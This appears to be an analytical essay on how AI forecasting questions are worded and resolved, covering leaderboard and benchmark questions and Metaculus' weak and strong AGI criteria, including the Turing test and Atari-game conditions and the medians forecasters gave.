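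The criteria had to define ordering "using" an AI, because the title leaves it open. It could mean that the AI places and pays for the order, fills a basket for the customer to approve, or recommends a drink and passes the customer to another app. Companies have since built products that fall between these. PYMNTS's *Welcome to Vibe Ordering, ChatGPT Is Taking Your Order Now* reports that Starbucks customers can find a drink in ChatGPT but buy it through Starbucks, and that Little Caesars customers build an order in ChatGPT and pay in the pizza chain's app. Two forecasters who both predicted these products in January 2025 could still have disagreed about the answer to the question.

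Questions about public leaderboards avoid vague verbs like "order", but they depend on a website staying the same. Metaculus' *Will a Gemini model be ranked #1 overall on the Chatbot Arena* (2025) was about a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. When Metaculus annulled the question, 81 forecasters put the probability at about 70%. The Arena had changed its layout shortly before the question opened, but this may not have been the reason for the annulment.

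Good Judgment's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* relied on the same leaderboard and resolved to Google after the change. A note dated May 27, 2025, had clarified that the "Text Arena" ranking would decide the outcome. Under the question's text, ties would go to the model with the higher score, then to the one with more votes. The note was a good use of a clarification because the text ranking was the natural successor to the old one and few forecasters could have been relying on any other reading.

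### Questions about what a company says

The drafting rules discourage questions that depend on somebody saying particular words, but Metaculus has run some anyway. "Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?" had 121 forecasters and resolved as No. "Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?", from a tournament for forecasting bots, also resolved as No.

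Neither question resolved as Ambiguous, but this is only weak evidence against the rule, because the Admin has nothing to interpret when a company makes no claim. If an OpenAI executive had said that GPT-5 was "AGI by some definitions" or "what people used to call AGI", forecasters would have had the same argument as over a politician's partial concession. A question writer can reduce this risk by listing who has to make the claim, where, and in roughly what terms.

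These questions have one advantage over most questions about AGI, which is that their titles mention a claim and their outcomes depend on one. A reader is therefore unlikely to mistake the forecast for one about the technology. But the outcome is weak evidence of what a company's model can do, because the company may announce AGI to attract investors or avoid the word for legal reasons.

### Benchmarks with clear numbers

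Benchmark scores seem to be the best way to avoid these disputes. *AI forecasting one year in* describes an August 2021 contest in which forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. The two best known were MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from high school to postgraduate level. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%.

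| Date | Contest forecast for MATH, made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% |

These misses happened because forecasters badly underestimated progress, not because of the questions' wording, and the size of the errors could be measured. Such questions can also be used to compare groups of forecasters. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) opened in July 2022, just after the jump to 50%, and the June 2023 result fell well within the range its forecasters thought likely. Metaculus forecasters also did well on MMLU, where GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Forecasters on Hypermind, another platform, had a median of 72.5% for MMLU in July 2022, and the result was far outside their range.

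Even so, MATH produced a small dispute over wording and intent, because the meaning of a score depends on which tools the question's author allows. In August 2023, GPT-4 with a tool for running code reached 84.3%, almost 15 points above the June record. Many competition problems become much easier when a program can try a thousand possible answers, and the people whose scores served as the human comparison had no calculators. This is a good reason to exclude such results if the aim is to measure mathematical reasoning. Someone who wants to know what AI systems can do in practice would include them, because users have the tools too.

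The larger problem is saturation, when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked what the record would be by 2025. The final Community Prediction was 95% and the result was 94.8%. The forecast was very accurate, but by then there was little left to predict. There is also little left to predict in a current question on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Metaculus lists 755 forecasters, with a median of 96.5% for the highest score before 2027 and a range of 94.4% to 98.3%. Any score in that range would mean AI had nearly solved the test, and the last few points may depend partly on errors in the answer key.

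*Best practices for question writing* calls a related mistake "failed parameter tuning", which means choosing a threshold that leaves little interesting uncertainty. Its example is a question on when AI could do 100% of jobs, where the answer might depend on one peculiar occupation and differ greatly from the answer for 99.999%. A benchmark question can start with a well-chosen threshold and develop this problem as scores rise. The date on which AI first passed 50% on MATH was informative because forecasters had expected it about three years later. A question on whether the record will rise from 96% to 97% is equally easy to resolve, but the answer would provide almost no information about progress.

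A high score can also mean less than people expected when they chose the benchmark. A good part of MATH consists of routine problems that ordinary algebra software can solve, despite its reputation for competition-level difficulty. Forecasters who took 80% on MATH as a sign of general mathematical ability were assuming a connection that nobody had checked very carefully.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested whether benchmarks and other measures of progress moved together. The funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Some of the other 42 were not yet due. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress.

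AI may have been improving quickly on tests while its effects elsewhere lagged behind. Prieto mentions this interpretation but doubts that all the other measures were relevant. The computing questions partly tracked a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Those questions were easy to resolve but poorly aligned with AI progress, so the comparison is hard to interpret. Rethink Priorities recommends asking about several proxies at once. The survey in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* does something similar, with about half its questions on benchmarks for AI research and the rest on real-world effects. Using several proxies helps only if each is plausibly connected to what the question's author wants to know.

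Some achievements are hard enough that a question about them can be informative without specifying a percentage. Alexander notes that in summer 2026, top forecasters, human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one within months. Wording still matters, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after a solution is published. A question on whether an AI's proof would win the prize in 2026 would therefore have resolved No.

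## What the two AGI questions measure

Metaculus' two best-known AI questions ask when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. Each resolves to the date the public first hears of a single system that can do four specific things. The user Anthony, presumably Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre, set out the four requirements for the weaker version in January 2020 (*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, 2020). Matthew Barnett wrote the stronger version that August (*When will the first general AI system be devised*, 2020).

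### The conditions

| Ability | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Average 90% on MMLU |
| Problem-solving | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, with one attempt at each |
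| Action | Learn the game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions |

Winograd schemas are sentences containing a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" must refer to the trophy. The SAT is an American college entrance exam, and APPS is a collection of programming problems. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game from 1984. AI systems played it poorly for years because a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points.

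A single "unified" system must have all four abilities, so a developer can't qualify by bundling four specialised programs. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays.

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the weak question as it stood in 2023. The question could resolve through a demonstration that a system had the required abilities or through a "confident credible statement by its developers" that it did. If people disagreed, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice would vote. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* preserves the older text of the strong question, which lists the same two routes and a third, in which a similar committee could settle the question by itself.

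The weak question would have trouble getting a moderator's approval today because the drafting rules discourage giving the author a vote on disputes and relying on a developer's statement for resolution. The Atari condition also refers readers to a "closely-related question" elsewhere on the site, although the outcome doesn't formally depend on that question.

### How the wording has changed

In early quotations, the weak question opens by defining "an artificial general intelligence". By 2023 the same sentence defined an "AI system". The strong question's title also avoids the term, but in March 2026 its web address still contained "date-of-artificial-general-intelligence". Removing "AGI" brought the text closer to what the criteria measure, but most people who quote the forecasts still call them AGI forecasts.

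The weak question also seems to have dropped a limit that affects the answer. Its 2023 text allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in a system's training data. In the January 2026 comments on Colbourn's *AI Risk timelines* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the user fergusq complained that models have probably seen most of the relevant exams, which would be an odd complaint if the limit still applied. Dropping it was sensible, since a lab may not know how many exams its data contains and has little reason to publish the number.

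The strong question has become easier. When *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) quoted it in February 2025, a system needed at least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average. By March 2026, Metaculus required only the average. The new version may well be better for readers, because a minimum for every subject can block a very capable system if one subject has a bad answer key. But about 1,500 people had already forecast on the old version, so a plot of the median over several years combines forecasts on slightly different questions.

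### How close the weak question is to resolving

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, argued in February 2026 that the Atari game was the only condition left to meet. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) summarises a later version of the argument, in which GPT-3 had met the Winograd condition, GPT-4 the SAT condition and GPT-4.5 the Turing test.

Mollick is clearly right about the SAT, since GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 and the 75th percentile in 2016 was 600. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Giving GPT-3 credit for the Winograd condition is generous, because GPT-3 scored under 80% on Winogrande, the example given in the criteria. Current models would almost certainly meet that condition.

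The Turing test is much more doubtful. GPT-4.5's best-known success came in five-minute conversations. *On the Loebner silver prize a Turing test* explains that each bot in a Loebner final faced four judges for 25 minutes each and had to fool two. The post describes this as the hardest of the four conditions, because judges can keep probing any weakness they find. A bot also has to hide its strengths, so it should probably pretend not to know the exact population of Norway, for instance.

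The word "reliably" is also unclear. A perfect imitation of a person would fool each judge half the time, so its chance of fooling at least two out of four is 11/16, or 69%. The criteria don't specify whether passing 69% of contests is reliable enough.

A qualifying test is still possible even though the Loebner Prize has ended, because the criteria, unlike those of the voided question about the silver medal, require only a test of the same type. Anyone with four judges, four volunteers and a chat program could organise one, but a trader in Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market that depends on a high-quality Turing test, doubted that anyone had planned such a test. Another trader on Manifold sold their shares partly because the test would require a "deeply misaligned" model. That is too strong, since a model that plays a human on instruction is no more a liar than an actor is. But commercial models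 tend to admit that they are AI and to refuse certain requests in a recognisable style, so a lab would probably have to prepare a special version.

### What counts as playing the game

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an attempt to play Montezuma's Revenge with Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a computer through its screen. Operator had trouble with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. In September 2026, the investor Joey Krug posted a video of the much stronger GPT-6 Astra playing the game, with pauses while the model reasoned. Whether play like this meets the condition depends on how an Admin interprets a few words of it.

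The criteria allow "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play". This seems to be a limit on practice, though a strict reader could take it to mean that the game must keep running while the model thinks. Researchers often train AI on sped-up copies of a game, and "the equivalent of" looks like a way to convert that training into human hours. At 60 frames per second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, whereas the leading Atari programs of 2020 trained on billions. If the aim was to rule out that much practice, pauses shouldn't matter, because no game time passes during them.

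"Learn" is harder to interpret. A language model has probably read guides to the game, so it may know the map before it starts. Fergusq points out that a developer could also train a model on very similar games and then spend less than 100 hours on this one. The question limits the system to visual inputs and standard controls, but it doesn't limit what the system may know beforehand. The old SAT condition did limit training data, so the author would probably have mentioned such a limit here if he had wanted one. Either way, there is good evidence that Astra can learn new games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested it on unfamiliar games in which speed doesn't matter, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

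The same test shows why people could disagree about whether a system is "unified". A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and manages its notes, and Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. If someone wrote a harness specifically for Montezuma's Revenge, a sceptic could say that the system was partly "cobbled together", which the criteria forbid. The requirement to explore "all 24 rooms" is clearer, but the criteria don't specify whether the player has to visit them all in a single game or can combine rooms from several attempts.

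A recording of Astra reaching every room within the practice limit should count, even with pauses. No Admin seems to have ruled on any of these points.

OpenAI could avoid most of the argument by stating that Astra meets all four conditions. It has come close to making the larger claim that it has reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. His belief shouldn't resolve the question, because it doesn't address specific conditions such as those on Atari games and Turing tests.

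The weak question may already have an answer, because Metaculus would backdate a late ruling. If Admins decided in 2028 that Astra had met all four conditions at its launch, the answer would be September 2026. Forecasters therefore have to consider how people will judge past systems as well as how fast new ones will improve.

### What holds back the strong question

In early 2025, Ånestrand thought robotics and APPS were the conditions furthest from being met. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, and later models passed 90%. For APPS, Ånestrand could give only GPT-4's score of 22% and a guess that OpenAI's o3 would exceed 50%. Developers had not tested most of the best models on either benchmark.

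Today's models are far better at programming, so APPS is probably an obstacle only if its test cases are faulty. If more than a tenth of the problems had faulty tests, even a perfect programmer could score below 90%. A lab would also have to run APPS, which it no longer has much reason to care about.

The model car and the Turing test are more serious obstacles. Assembling the car requires dexterous robot hands as well as a system that can follow instructions, and better language models help with only part of that. The Turing test lasts two hours, and Admins decide whether it is well designed. One successful demonstration is enough for either condition. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement to pass the Turing test "reliably", but it makes the question easier to resolve.

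### Do the conditions add up to AGI?

Fergusq argues that the criteria don't measure general intelligence. A lab could take an existing model and fine-tune it on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. One network would handle all of these tasks and could talk about them as it worked, so it would count as unified. But it might be no better than the original model at anything else, and fine-tuning could make it worse.

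Greg Colbourn replied that such different tasks were chosen because a single system able to do them all would be general enough to do many others. He later accepted that the criteria permit narrow training, but noted that nobody seemed to be doing it. Fergusq reads the text more accurately, but Colbourn is right that the conditions can still be useful evidence. A system that meets them without special preparation probably has broad abilities, but this no longer holds if a lab trains for the conditions in order to announce "AGI", which fergusq half expects.

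A more basic problem is that most of the tasks are short. An AI could pass a two-hour conversational test and several exams and still be unable to run a project for a month. Ånestrand warns that a system meeting the strong criteria might not be able to replace human workers. In April 2026, traders in a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not be comfortable calling the system that resolves Metaculus's question AGI.

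The criteria can also be too demanding. The designer Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did at least as well as a well-educated teenager on most short intellectual tasks. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the weak question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020. By September 2026, Astra had helped solve open problems in mathematics, but the strong question was still unresolved because its model car requirement had not been met.

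Defenders can fairly say that a forecasting site needs conditions it can check, and that any list of them will look arbitrary in borderline cases. Fergusq's own suggestion, to forecast automated AI research directly, has the same problem. Metaculus has a question about an AI that could build a programming system able to write speech-recognition software "from scratch". Some commenters think existing models already qualify, because the task requires little more than standard code and public data, while others seem to assume the AI must invent a new design.

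Critics also suspect that many forecasters answer the title and ignore the criteria. The strong question's page offers weak evidence for this. It lists twelve "key factors" that users think will affect the date, including regulation, funding and a war over Taiwan, but none mentions robots or Turing tests. The evidence is weak because people don't take the feature very seriously. On the weak question, for example, 22 people voted on a factor about an AI attending art school in Vienna. Some forecasters do read the criteria. One trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on No because of the Atari game and the "unified" clause. Mollick has also remarked that forecasters expect weak AGI later than they did before ChatGPT, which makes more sense if they were counting the remaining conditions than if everybody were forecasting general progress.

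### Barnett's replacement and other definitions

Barnett later called the strong question's definition out of date and recommended the one in a newer Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). The test lasts at least two hours. The judges and the human participants are all experts on how AI systems fail, and all try to expose the AI. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

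This rule fixes the problem with "reliably". With five human participants and ten judges, an AI that the judges can't tell from a person has a 1/6 chance of coming last with each judge, so it beats at least one human 5/6 of the time. It would pass the whole test more than 99% of the time, compared with 69% under the Loebner rules. The new question also has no robotics. In October 2025 its median was May 2029, about four years earlier than the strong question's. Different people forecast on the two, but much of the gap probably comes from the strong question's model car task. The creator of another AGI market on Manifold calls Barnett's test "necessary but not sufficient" for AGI. Somebody also still has to organise the test.

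Two other approaches don't rely on a short list of requirements. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU and APPS, proposed with colleagues to score AI on ten equally weighted areas of human cognition. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. These scores show gradual progress and specific weaknesses, which a date can't, although people could argue about the weights. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress and asks experts which one their fellow panellists will choose in 2030. The scenarios cover more of what people care about, but forecasters have to predict the judges' decisions, as they do with a Resolution Council.

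### What the forecasts show

The dates in the left-hand column are approximate because they come from stored copies of Metaculus' pages.

| Date of figures | Weak question, median | Strong question, median |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 4, 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | – |
| Summer 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |
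| December 2026 | – | April 15, 2030 |

The strong question's median moved back by three years in 2025 and then returned almost exactly to where it had started. The forecasts are also very uncertain. In summer 2026, the middle half of Metaculus's strong forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The weak question was still open, and its forecasters gave a 25% chance of a date before September 23, 2026.

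Metaculus forecasters also predict how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Their median in summer 2026 was 28.1 months. Added to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general AI". Adding medians gives only a rough date, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. Still, this order makes little sense if "general AI" is a step toward superintelligence, and more sense if the strong question measures when someone will get a robot to build a model car.

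The definition of AGI determines when the five years begin in questions about the world "five years after AGI". Forecasters expect 39.7% of Americans to have jobs at that point, compared with about 60% in recent years, and the world economy to grow 7.4% a year. These look like forecasts about AI that can do most paid work. If the five years began when a chatbot finished an Atari game, the same forecasters would presumably give very different numbers. Only 28 people answered the employment question and 35 the growth question, so neither figure is very reliable yet. A larger group of 168 gives a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, but forecasters couldn't receive points for correctly predicting extinction.
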